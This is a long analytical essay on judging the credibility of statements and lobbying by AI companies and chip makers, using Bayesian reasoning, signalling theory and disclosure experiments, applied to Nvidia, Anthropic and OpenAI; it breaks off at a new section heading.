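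Nvidia's stance on location tracking may serve its profits, even though it seems to conflict with them. The company made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for overseas neoclouds three days before Huang's Senate appearance, while Congress was preparing to require a way to track chips. If a tracking law is likely anyway, a company that cares only about profit may do better to build a system it controls and hope Congress accepts it. We would expect such a company to oppose tracking in 2025 and cooperate in late 2026, which is roughly what Nvidia did.

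A lab's financial interest in supporting mandatory testing depends mainly on how long the tests take. If they run alongside work the lab already does, Anthropic would pay a fee it would barely notice, while some smaller competitors would struggle to pay. If they delay each release by six weeks, the delay could cost far more than the fee. A legislator who wants to know what a lab expects from testing could ask whether it would accept a law with no deadline for the testers.

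A slowdown is the hardest case. In June, three days after confidentially filing for its share sale, Anthropic said in a report called *When AI builds itself* that it would pause only if its leading competitors verifiably did the same. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* stresses this condition. In *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, itbb points out that Anthropic planned its share sale on the assumption that AI development would continue, while its report said the world might need to stop it, but advises against concluding that the company is hypocritical. A company that cared only about profit would certainly be expected to set this condition. It might also campaign for a joint slowdown, depending on how long the slowdown would last.

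A joint delay of six weeks might cost Anthropic less than $1 billion, and might even help it by easing the price war. But if a two-year slowdown halved Anthropic's growth, so that its run rate rose by $5 billion a month instead of $10 billion, the run rate would end up $120 billion lower than otherwise. The gap would average $60 billion a year, so the company would lose about $120 billion in revenue over the two years, while many of its computing bills stayed the same. A lab that cared only about profit would support short delays that bound everyone and resist anything longer. Amodei's proposed waits of 60 to 90 days fall between the two, because each is short but would recur with every generation of models.

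Anthropic's leaders are also freer than most to give up profit. As a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated mission and the interests of people its conduct affects, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The seven founders together hold 50.1% of the ordinary votes, and a trust whose members are meant to have no financial interest in the company generally chooses most of the board. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted before the sale that some investors might pay less for the shares because of the company's legal status. Huang lacks such protection at Nvidia. He owns about 3.5% of the company, worth roughly $140 billion in mid-November, but his shares carry no extra votes, so the board could replace him if he decided that the world needed fewer chips.

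## How to weigh a statement from a company with a stake

Nvidia earns more when people worry less about AI, so Huang would have a reason to call the dangers exaggerated even if he knew they were serious. That doesn't make him wrong, but we learn little from hearing him say it. A statement is evidence for a claim only to the extent that the speaker is more likely to make it if the claim is true than if it is false. To estimate how likely the statement would be if the claim were false, it helps to work out what the company would say for profit alone.

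### How far a statement should move belief

Bayes' rule, named after an eighteenth-century clergyman, turns this comparison into a number:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the statement if the claim is true ÷ chance of the statement if it is false)

Odds of 1 mean a probability of 50%, and odds of 3 (three to one) mean 75%. In the cases below, the listener starts at 50%, and all the percentages are invented.

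Suppose a chip vendor says that fears about AI are overblown. Suppose also that vendors would say this 95% of the time if it were true and 85% of the time if it were false, because they want to sell chips either way. The statement should then raise a listener's odds from 1 to only 0.95 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.12, which moves the probability from 50% to about 53%.

| Statement | Claim | Chance of the statement if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief afterwards |
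|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vendor says fears are overblown | Fears are overblown | 95% | 85% | 53% |
| A lab asks for a rule that only costs it money | The danger is real | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| A lab asks for a rule that also hurts its rivals | The danger is real | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| A vendor declines to call fears overblown | The danger is real | 15% | 5% | 75% |

The lab's request is much weaker evidence of danger when the rule hurts its rivals. The lab is just as likely to make the request if the danger is real, but it now has a reason to make it even if there is no danger. The last row follows from the same assumptions as the first. We learn very little when a vendor says what everyone expects, but we would learn a lot if it stopped saying it.

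The result also depends on how likely a person thought the danger was before hearing the statement. Someone who started at 10% would move to 25%, not 75%, after the lab asked for a rule that only cost it money. So two careful people can hear the same statement and still disagree.

Repeating a claim adds very little evidence for it. If we applied the vendor's ratio once for each of ten interviews, our belief in the claim would reach about 75%. That would be too high, because the same interest motivates all ten statements, and after nine interviews the vendor was almost certain to say the same thing in the tenth.

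In the real dispute, Amodei's support for export limits resembles the rule that hurts rivals, because the limits would hurt Chinese labs most. His opposition to weakening liability is closer to the rule that only costs the lab money. Nobody can measure the percentages for either statement, but two people who disagree about Amodei can at least say whether they differ over how dangerous they thought AI was beforehand or over how likely a cynical lab would be to say the same thing.

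### What cheap talk can convey

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed speaker and a listener who knows that the speaker wants something different. In the model, the speaker reveals only a range that contains the truth. The closer their interests are, the more the listener can learn.

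This example is adapted from Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024). Suppose a lab knows that a danger is 0, 25, 50 or 75 on some scale. A legislator thinks the four levels are equally likely and will match her response to the level she expects. The lab wants a response 20 points above the true level. If she believed its figures, a lab that knew the danger was 0 would report 25, because a response of 25 is closer than a response of 0 to the 20 it wants. It would also exaggerate if the danger were 25 or 50, so she can't rely on its figures.

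But the lab can credibly tell her whether there is any danger at all. If it says there is none, she responds with 0. If it says there is some, she responds with 50, the average of the other three levels. A lab that knows there is no danger wants a response of 20, which is closer to 0 than to 50, so it tells the truth. At every other level it prefers 50 to 0, so it tells the truth there too. If the lab wanted a response 30 points too strong, it would prefer 50 to 0 even when it knew there was no danger. It would then always report danger, and the legislator would learn nothing.

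A rough claim from an executive with a stake can deserve more trust than the precise figure attached to it. Amodei has put the chance that AI goes very badly at one in four. Huang said there was a "0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*. Taken literally, a probability of 0% is one that no evidence could change. But many people who worry about AI would accept the rough claim that extinction by 2030 is very unlikely.

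A biased speaker can also be informative on questions the bias doesn't affect. Wolitzky describes a seller who wants to make a sale but doesn't care which of two goods the customer buys. The seller can credibly say which is better, and in the example this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds, so both sides gain. A lab that wants people to take AI more seriously in general might likewise be honest about whether hacking or biological weapons are the greater danger. It would lose that credibility if it sold a product that addressed only one of them.

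A listener can learn more from two speakers whose biases differ. Wolitzky shows that, under some conditions, both will tell the truth if the listener acts on their reports when they agree and does something both dislike when they don't. This wouldn't work reliably in Washington, because a legislature could hardly threaten to pass a law it knew to be bad for everyone. But agreement between opponents is still worth looking for if their interests conflict on the point. Huang and the labs agree that AI is becoming enormously powerful, but their agreement adds little because they all sell it.

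### Costly signals and admissions

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed how an act can be convincing where words are not, if the act is harder for those who lack the quality it is supposed to show. For example, if able students find a degree easier to get than other students do, employers can treat a degree as a signal of ability, even if the course taught nothing useful.

A lab that delays a model loses about the same revenue whether or not it believes the model is dangerous. But a lab that believes in the danger also expects to avoid an accident, so it expects to lose less overall. This is why a delay is more convincing than an essay about the danger. A delay is less convincing if it also wins goodwill from regulators and nervous customers, because a cynical lab would value that goodwill just as much. We should subtract what a company gains from a sacrifice before treating the sacrifice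 as proof of sincerity.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, to fully verifiable information. Most statements fall somewhere in between. A podcast interview is close to the first end. Testimony to Congress and share prospectuses are further along, because the law punishes people who knowingly lie in them. That threat deters false statements of fact more than insincere forecasts, since a prosecutor would struggle to show that an executive didn't believe a prediction.

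Admissions can be strong evidence even without a penalty. American courts usually exclude second-hand statements, but they make an exception if the speaker can't testify and the statement was so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. The same reasoning applies outside court. Huang, the head of Nvidia, told the Senate that smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia's chips, which could lead to tighter controls on his own sales. Investigations had made a denial awkward by then, but he would hardly have said it if he thought it was false, and Nvidia's critics, who have the opposite interest, say the same. His statement a year earlier that Nvidia had found no diversion was worth much less, because he would have wanted to say that whether or not it was true.

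### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle, an economist who worked on regulation for the US government, noticed in the 1970s that companies did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared he would get rid of them. His 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists* explained this using laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported such laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for a law that also helped the bootleggers.

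The theory helps explain why a rule passes, but we can't use it to judge whether the rule is good. The law did what the Baptists hoped if people drank less on Sundays, and failed if they just bought from bootleggers instead. We could find out by measuring how much people drank, without knowing the bootleggers' motives.

A single AI company can contain both people who support a rule on principle and people who would profit from it. A researcher at Anthropic may want mandatory testing because she fears an accident, while a shareholder wants it because a smaller competitor would struggle to pay. Principle and profit also overlap on Nvidia's side. In July 2026 Nvidia organised an open letter against restrictions on open-weight models. Many people support open-weight models on principle, and the models also help to sell chips. According to Masnick, in *ai safety*, OpenAI and Google did not sign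 at first but joined within days, after their absence had become news. Their signatures are weaker evidence of conviction than they seem. Signing appears to go against their interest, because cheap open models compete with the ones they sell, but it also ended some bad publicity. Anthropic did not sign. It says it opposes a ban on open-weight models, but Masnick thinks it wants to ban everything that makes them good.

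David Sacks, an investor who was President Trump's AI adviser, makes the strongest accusation of this kind against Anthropic when he says it uses fear to obtain rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) recounts how the dispute flared up in August 2026. On the podcast Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense", and Sacks replied that Amodei had not denied it himself. None of this is strong evidence either way, because Baker was passing on a private remark from people he didn't name, and Anthropic would have issued a denial whether or not Amodei had said it.

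In a post on X responding to the podcast, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading labs and favour smaller competitors, often by exempting companies below a certain size, and that a regulation's effect on competition depends on what is in it. In the exchange that followed, Sacks made an argument that doesn't depend on Amodei's character. He wrote that models would wait in long queues for a regulator's approval, as Americans do for driving licences at state DMV offices, and that America would fall behind China, which would not accept the same limits.

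Kahn sides mostly with Amodei. He notes that food-safety rules are easier for restaurant chains to follow than for family businesses, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. He adds that some of China's AI rules, such as those on labelling AI-generated content, are stricter than America's. The restaurant comparison is limited because there are only a handful of frontier labs, and losing one would matter much more. But Kahn is right to look at the effects of rules. If Sacks could show that a particular bill would delay every model by a year, that would be a serious objection whatever Amodei's motives were.

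Sacks and Baker have interests too, since they invest in technology companies and regulation can reduce the value of those companies. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, also has an interest because China is a rival of the United States. It called Amodei's request for a slower pace a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because of his interests has to discount these accusations for the same reason.

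### Are the warnings marketing?

Huang suspects that the labs frighten people to create demand. "Who doesn't want their market to be hysterical about their product?" he asked at the Goldman Sachs conference, according to Axios. That may be true of some warnings about hacking, but the labs' leaders probably didn't invent the danger to sell products, because some of them described it before they had anything to sell. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei co-wrote a paper in 2016, while he was at Google, on how AI systems might cause accidents. These early writings don't rule out commercial motives for their later statements, because a worry they already held could have become useful to their business.

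Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". He knew many of these people as colleagues, and after resigning he had less reason to promote Anthropic's products, so his account is good evidence that their fear is sincere.

Sincerity is only weak evidence that a speaker is right. Suppose we knew that a lab's researchers sincerely believed in a danger. If the danger were real, perhaps 80% of such groups would believe in it. If it weren't, perhaps 50% still would, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to join a lab that talks about safety. If we started out 50% confident in the danger, our confidence should rise only to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 62%. The same is true of optimists. Somebody who has spent decades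 building a chip company probably expects computing to do more good than harm, and would probably expect the same of AI even if it were an exception.

Some critics believe the labs' fears are sincere but still distrust their proposals. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) interviewed the competition-policy expert Max von Thun, who thinks that the labs' leaders hold their views very sincerely but that their companies are commercially vulnerable. The article connects the labs' warnings with the rise of cheaper Chinese open-weight models. The timing fits a commercial motive, but it also fits sincere concern. The attack on Hugging Face and the new hacking abilities of models such as Claude Mythos also came in 2026, and they would have made a sincere lab more worried.

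The journalist Shakeel Hashim made the opposite complaint early in 2026, when Amodei was still recommending that legislators begin with transparency. In Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, Hashim argued that this was far too timid for someone who expected extremely powerful AI within a year or two. California had taken almost three years after ChatGPT's release to pass even a light transparency law. Hashim wrote that by asking for so little, Amodei made it easy to dismiss his warnings as hype. Comparing a person's proposals with their warnings is a useful test of sincerity, because someone who believes a danger is urgent should want urgent measures. Amodei now does much better on this test, since he has asked for mandatory testing and a government power to stop training, but these stricter requests expose him more to Sacks's accusation. Nothing Amodei could propose would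 count in his favour if critics treat modest proposals as proof of hype and strict ones as proof of regulatory capture.

### What experiments say about disclosed interests

Journalists often mention a speaker's stake and leave readers to allow for it. In a well-known experiment reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people didn't allow for it enough. They estimated the value of the coins in six jars, which held between $10.01 and $27.06. They saw each jar for only about ten seconds, from about three feet away, but had advice from someone who had examined it closely. Decision Science News' *Honesty, No longer the best policy?* describes the design in detail.

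The experimenters paid every estimator for accuracy. They paid one group of advisers for their estimators' accuracy too, and paid the others more when their estimators' estimates were higher. For half of these conflicted advisers, a note directly below the advice disclosed to the estimator how the adviser was paid.

The jars held a little over $18 on average. Advisers who earned more from accurate estimates suggested about $16, those with a hidden conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Cain and his colleagues suggest that disclosure made the advice worse because advisers may have felt free to exaggerate once they had given a warning, and may have exaggerated more to make up for the discount they expected. The estimators discounted the advice, but not enough.

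One reason is that people find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it, an effect called anchoring. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes a study in which people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number and then guessed the year of Attila the Hun's defeat in Europe. Their guesses followed their phone numbers, even though the numbers had nothing to do with Attila. Someone who hears that the chance of catastrophe is 25%, or 0%, may be drawn towards that figure even while remembering why the speaker might have chosen it.

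Later experiments have disagreed about how much harm disclosure does. The evidence that it can lead advisers to exaggerate is more consistent than the evidence that it affects the people they advise. Some experiments found that disclosure improved the advice, for example when listeners learned how accurate earlier advice had been or could punish bad advisers. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that those experiments made lying unrealistically obvious, because advisers knew the true value within such a narrow range that bad advice had to be deliberate. Cain has a stake in this argument because it defends his own earlier findings, but readers can check it by comparing the experiments' designs.

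The objection also helps to sort statements about AI by whether anyone can check them. Nobody knows the chance of a catastrophe, so nobody can catch Huang or Amodei lying about it, and disclosing their interests will do little to restrain them. But investigators can count the chips Nvidia sold to Megaspeed, so an executive who gives a false number risks exposure.

Cain and Banker stress that most bias is unintentional. When the evidence is unclear, a doctor who earns more from one treatment asks which is best for his patients and sincerely concludes that it is the one that pays him more. The evidence about AI is at least as unclear, so Huang and Amodei could both believe what they say and still be biased.

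Hearing from somebody without a stake seems to help more than disclosure does. *Biased Advice* (Robertson, 2010) repeated and extended the work of Cain and his colleagues, and found that access to an unbiased adviser did more than anything else to improve people's decisions. Disclosure helped when such an adviser was also available, but it could hurt people when the conflicted advice was sound, because it gave them a reason to reject it. Participants were also poor judges of when they needed an unbiased opinion, so a legislature may do better to arrange one routinely than to wait until somebody asks.

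Disclosure can also help when advisers have a way to avoid a conflict of interest. Medical Xpress (2014) describes a series of experiments in which advisers who could choose how to earn their money tended to choose an arrangement without a conflict if they would otherwise have had to disclose one. In one experiment, with 248 participants, advisers also tended to do this when disclosure was voluntary, and they then told people that they had no conflict. Nvidia and Anthropic can't give up their stake in AI, but an academic who advises a legislature can turn down consulting work from both.

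In surveys that the Pew Research Center published in April 2025, 59% of American adults and 55% of AI experts had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. The question didn't distinguish chip makers from labs, so the answers don't show which side people trust more or whom they would hold responsible for an accident. Amodei told his critics in August that the public's hostility to AI was "fundamentally a crisis of trust", and that the companies had not yet delivered the benefits they promised. He may be right, but distrusting everyone equally isn't a good way to learn about AI, because someone who ignored all company statements would also have missed Huang's admission about smuggling.

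### Judging Huang and judging his arguments

Erik Gordon, the business professor who thinks Huang is sincere but also promoting his own financial interests, told Axios that Huang would be more credible if he acknowledged people's fears and explained specifically why they should be less afraid. Specific reasons would also help listeners, who could check them without having to trust him.

In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, recommends "bounded distrust". He expects Huang to make self-serving arguments and frame them aggressively, but not usually to make factual claims that others can prove false. When Huang praised Nvidia's relationship with its manufacturer TSMC, Mowshowitz commented, "If this wasn't true, he would still say the same thing." By Bayes' rule, a statement that Huang would make whether or not it was true is not evidence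 that it is true. Mowshowitz discloses that he owns Nvidia shares, so he is arguing against his own financial interest when he opposes Nvidia's sales to China.

Mowshowitz thinks Huang sincerely doubts that superintelligence is coming but only pretends not to understand the case against selling chips to China. Both judgments could be right, but outsiders can't confirm either. They can, however, examine Huang's arguments. Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that China already has plenty of computing power, and also that America would lose something important if Chinese companies stopped using Nvidia's chips. Mowshowitz considers these claims contradictory, but both could be true if Huawei replaced every missing Nvidia chip with one of its own. China would then have as much computing power as before, while Nvidia would lose its customers. Whether this could happen depends on how many good chips Huawei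 can make. Mowshowitz says far too few, and anyone can investigate that without judging Huang's sincerity.

In September, CBS News asked Huang why Americans should believe him about AI safety when his company has so much to gain. He answered that Nvidia's success depends on the safe deployment of products, and that the company's value would fall if deployment stopped being safe. This is partly true, since a terrible accident could frighten away customers and bring strict regulation. But Nvidia wouldn't bear most of the harm, so its interest in preventing an accident is smaller than the public's. Huang would also have had reason to give the same answer if he privately thought AI was very dangerous.

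Anthropic also tells investors that failing to manage the risks would damage its business. If a commercial interest in safety were a reason to believe Huang when he says the danger is small, it would be an equally good reason to believe Amodei when he says it is large. They can't both be right about the danger, so we can't use the fact that accidents are bad for business to decide which of them to believe.

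## Comparing words with lobbying and conduct

A company usually gives up more by acting than by speaking, but some acts take little sacrifice too. For each act by Nvidia, Anthropic or OpenAI, it helps to ask whether the company gave up much by its own standards, whether it could easily undo the act, and whether the act limited what it could do later. Most acts have both an innocent and a self-interested explanation, and an outsider can choose between them only with a fact that fits just one.

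### Could Nvidia track its chips?

In May 2025 legislators introduced the Chip Security Act, the chip-tracking bill. That month Huang told reporters there was "no evidence" that anyone was smuggling Nvidia's chips to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. Former congressional staffers told the news site Semafor that Nvidia also told Congress in 2025 that it couldn't do what the bill would require. By their account, the company said that tracking would take entirely new technology and that smugglers could easily fool the tracking. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) summarises Semafor's report.

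Nvidia had been demonstrating the location feature privately for some months before it announced the service now called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, TRT World reported at the time. Even so, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the main trade group for American chip companies and one to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) rejected "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms".

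Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review on 12 November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had given him a different answer in private. He said their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster is the only source for this account. Infobae notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster also wants the bill to pass, so he has more reason to repeat the remark than any doubts that came with it. The main evidence that tracking was feasible is Nvidia's announcement of Fleet Intelligence almost a year earlier.

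The innocent explanation is that Nvidia and the association were talking about different things. A tool that a willing customer installs is much easier to build than one that must work against a smuggler, and the association also speaks for companies that may not have Nvidia's technology. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that the bill would accept site inspections or companies' own attestations as well as electronic signals, so the people who told Foster they could comply may have had the easiest option in mind. The self-interested explanation is that Nvidia called tracking impossible to avoid a rule that might cost it sales, while building the feature in case the rule passed.

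The innocent explanation accounts fairly well for the association's statement but less well for what the former staffers describe, because the feature Nvidia was demonstrating in late 2025 relied on security functions already built into its newest chips. If Nvidia told Congress that tracking needed entirely new technology, either its lobbyists didn't know what its engineers were doing or they misled the staffers. The dates of the first working prototype and of the briefings would help to decide which, as would e-mails showing what the lobbyists knew. Some of this evidence may come out, because Senator Tim Scott said at the 3 December hearing that he would demand that Nvidia preserve all relevant documents, according to Hendrix's transcript.

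Nvidia's objection to shut-off switches doesn't apply to this bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* points out that the bill's text explicitly doesn't require them. Some of the bill's supporters have a stake too. Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China* quotes an NBC News report that six companies specialising in tracking sensitive shipments had endorsed the bill, and they might gain business if it passed.

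Nvidia's account of smuggling changed even more than its account of tracking. In early October 2026, it told MIT Technology Review that the known diversion was negligible compared with the computing capacity China already had. On 1 December, Huang told House members in a closed interview that some of Nvidia's chips had been diverted to China. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s top lawyer Tim Teter heads into lawmakers’ grilling on compliance* describes this as a reversal of years of denials. The two statements are compatible, since the first also acknowledged some diversion, but both conflict with Huang's May 2025 claim of "no evidence" unless he received the evidence later.

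### Senator Banks's $5 million

The GAIN AI Act would have let American companies buy advanced AI chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. In September 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Letter re GAIN AI Act 9.5.25* (2025) expressed "serious concerns" about the bill to the leaders of Congress. That December, Huang met President Trump and, separately, Republican senators. He told reporters that American companies should have "the best and the most and first", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). Although this sounds like the purpose of the Act, Nvidia was leading a successful campaign to remove it from the annual defence bill.

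Jim Banks, the Indiana senator behind the GAIN AI Act, confronted Huang about this at the hearing on 3 December 2026. He said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill, and that Huang had called it "detrimental" to the United States. Huang replied that he didn't recall saying so and didn't know the bill's details. Huang had said it to reporters on Capitol Hill at the end of 2025, as Eastland reports.

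Banks's figure is close to Nvidia's total reported spending on federal lobbying in 2025, on all subjects. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* puts that total at $4.9 million, about seven times the 2024 figure, while Infobae gives $6 million. Nvidia's disclosures list 34 lobbyists for 2025, up from four in 2022, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. So Banks was right about the size of the operation, but Nvidia can't have spent the whole sum on one bill. His figure also leaves out the chip association, which spent $1.8 million on lobbying that year. A former association official told CBS News that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, dominated the association and that it came to echo Nvidia. Nvidia says Teter engages in "respectful back-and-forth" on issues critical to the company.

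It is consistent to want American customers served first and to think a law is a bad way to do it. That would be a good defence for Nvidia, but Huang weakened it by saying he didn't know the details. He can't have thought much about the bill's method if he didn't know what it was. Nvidia's order records would be better evidence than his memory. If American buyers were waiting for chips while Nvidia filled comparable orders from China, the company wasn't following the principle Huang stated. If American buyers weren't waiting, Nvidia could argue that the bill solved a problem that didn't exist.

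Nvidia's private requests about export licences raise a similar question. Semafor reported that in January 2026 Teter joined a call with more than a dozen officials who were drafting conditions for sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. The draft would have required sellers to know who a cloud provider's customers were before shipping, and to vet anyone buying more than a few thousand chips. Teter called the first requirement a deal-killer, and the company wanted to raise the vetting threshold to tens of thousands of chips, according to Freedom Bunker. The Commerce Department's export bureau says it routinely discusses licence conditions with companies, and a condition can be impractical. But granting these requests would have left Nvidia knowing less about its customers, and later that year Huang cited distance from the final buyers as a reason smuggling was hard to prevent. To tell a practical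 objection from an excuse, officials could ask what the checks would have cost and whether Nvidia offered a cheaper way to get the same information.

### What Huang's answers are worth

Huang's House interview lasted 11 hours. Ynet reports that, by the committee leaders' count, he said 138 times that he didn't remember and 122 times that he didn't know, or about one such answer every two and a half minutes. Lawyers advise witnesses not to guess, and the head of a company as large as Nvidia can't know every customer, so the count by itself is weak evidence of evasion.

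Teter's interview the next day makes it somewhat stronger. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Teter "knew all the answers" and contradicted Huang in several places, according to Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026). So the company had much of the information, but it is unclear whether that information reached Huang. His messages might show this, but he testified that he routinely deletes them. Executives who fear leaks commonly auto-delete their messages, though the practice also protects people who have something to hide. It would count heavily against Huang only if he kept deleting messages after learning that investigators would want them.

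Some of Huang's answers are more informative. He angered the House members by telling them that selling Blackwell chips to China would benefit the United States. A witness who only wanted to please his audience would have kept quiet, so he may well believe the claim, though the sales would also benefit Nvidia. By contrast, according to the House members' account in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia made a secret agreement with the Chinese Communist Party*, he softened his opposition to laws against diversion. He gave up little by doing so, because Congress was already close to passing them.

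In his prepared testimony for the Senate, Huang described export compliance as essential to national security. Tom's Hardware reports that Teter knew of no post-shipment checks on the H200s Nvidia sold to China under licence, although the company had received internal reports of possible diversion. Someone else at Nvidia may have made such checks. If so, the company can easily prove it by producing the inspection records.

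### Computing time for British researchers

In October 2026 Nvidia promised $250 million over five years for AI safety research in the United Kingdom. King (2026), in *Would halt chip supply to buyers who develop unsafe AI*, reports that the support will consist of time on advanced computers. Researchers at several institutions, including the University of Oxford and University College London, will use it to study safeguards and ways to control AI agents.

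At its latest pace, Nvidia takes in $250 million in under five hours. The gift may cost it less than that, because Nvidia may value computing time at more than it spends to provide it. If it counts an hour at $4 and spends $2, a gift worth $250 million to the universities costs the company $125 million. The gift is still large for academic safety research, where a shortage of computing power often limits which experiments people can run.

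Nvidia may simply have given researchers what it has most of and what they most need. It also gains some goodwill and a generation of researchers used to its systems. In the same interview, Huang said that AI will monitor other AI and that "we should accelerate AI technology", which would sell more chips. It would help to know who chooses the projects, whether the researchers can publish results that embarrass Nvidia, and whether any of the work concerns Nvidia's own duties, such as preventing chip diversion. A programme that studied only how to make agents safe to deploy would be useful, but a company that sells chips for agents would also have a commercial reason to fund it.

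### Delays, computing power and models held back

Anthropic's delay of pretraining by at least six weeks is the most expensive of the labs' recent acts, since it could cost the company between a few hundred million and several billion dollars. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Anthropic says it will use the time to improve safeguards, and it has reportedly moved staff to that work. Amodei wrote that the company could wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress, according to The Business Times.

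The self-interested explanation is that Anthropic took credit for a delay that would have happened anyway, or for one that would lose it little ground to rivals, since OpenAI had recently announced delays of its own. The announcement also came while Congress was considering AI legislation and less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. The shares rose more than 10% that day, but they were recovering from a fall the week before. We can't tell how much the delay contributed to the rise, but there is no sign that investors punished the company for it.

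Anthropic could answer most of these doubts by showing that the chips, data and staff were ready on the original date. How it used the chips during the six weeks also matters, because it gave up much less if they trained a different commercial model than if they ran safety experiments or stood idle. The most convincing evidence would be a list of conditions for restarting, written before the delay, and an outside evaluator's confirmation that Anthropic met them.

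OpenAI has reportedly shifted 5 to 10% of its computing resources to safety, but its record is a reason for caution. In July 2023 it promised 20% of the computing power it had then secured to a new team working on how to control superintelligent AI. In May 2024, Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received it, and OpenAI disbanded the team that month. A percentage can also mislead when the total is growing. If a lab moves 10% of its computing power to safety and then doubles the total within a year, its other work still ends up with 80% more than before. To judge the shift, outsiders would need to know the starting share, what the company counts as safety, and how much of the computing power the safety researchers used.

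The labs have also held back models. Anthropic had a version of Claude in 2022 and chose not to release it, partly to avoid speeding up the race, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic's decision is one of the few acts in the dispute that a company couldn't undo, because it never got back the chance to be first. But Anthropic was a small company that might have struggled to serve millions of users, and nobody knew then how popular chatbots would become, so the decision probably looked like a smaller sacrifice at the time than it does now. OpenAI gives up less by restricting Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, because it can still sell the rest of the model.

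### Promises that the labs weakened

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense to stop while competitors went ahead. Under the new policy, Anthropic instead promised to report regularly on risk and publish safety goals. OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another lab released a high-risk model without comparable ones.

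The labs' argument about competition supports both changes, and a company that can't keep a promise does better to say so than to break it quietly. But a promise to pause doesn't restrict a company until a model comes close to the limit, so a company interested only in profit would also make the promise early and drop it as its models approached that limit. Internal forecasts from the months before each change would help show which explanation is right. If Anthropic's staff expected the next model to trigger a pause, self-interest becomes a much more likely explanation.

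The November delay came after Anthropic had given up the promise. This makes the delay better evidence of what its leaders want now, because no policy of their own forced them to stop. Without the promise, though, outsiders can't predict what the company will do next time.

OpenAI and Anthropic have moved in opposite directions on state AI laws. Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. The next year OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety precautions from developers of the largest models, arguing that the federal government should set such rules. In March 2025 it proposed regulatory relief in return for cooperation with the federal government, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026). Anthropic at first asked California to remove the parts of SB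 1047 that would have let the state act before any harm occurred. After the bill was amended, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it, and in 2025 Anthropic endorsed its milder successor, SB 53. Amodei now wants the federal government to have the power to stop training before any harm occurs, which is far stricter than the provisions his company asked California to remove in 2024.

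There is a reasonable case for one national law instead of fifty state laws, but preferring a national law is also convenient for a company when Congress seems unlikely to pass one. A lab that sincerely wants federal rules should support a specific federal bill, including the parts that would hurt the lab, and should accept state laws until that bill passes.

### Lobbyists and election money

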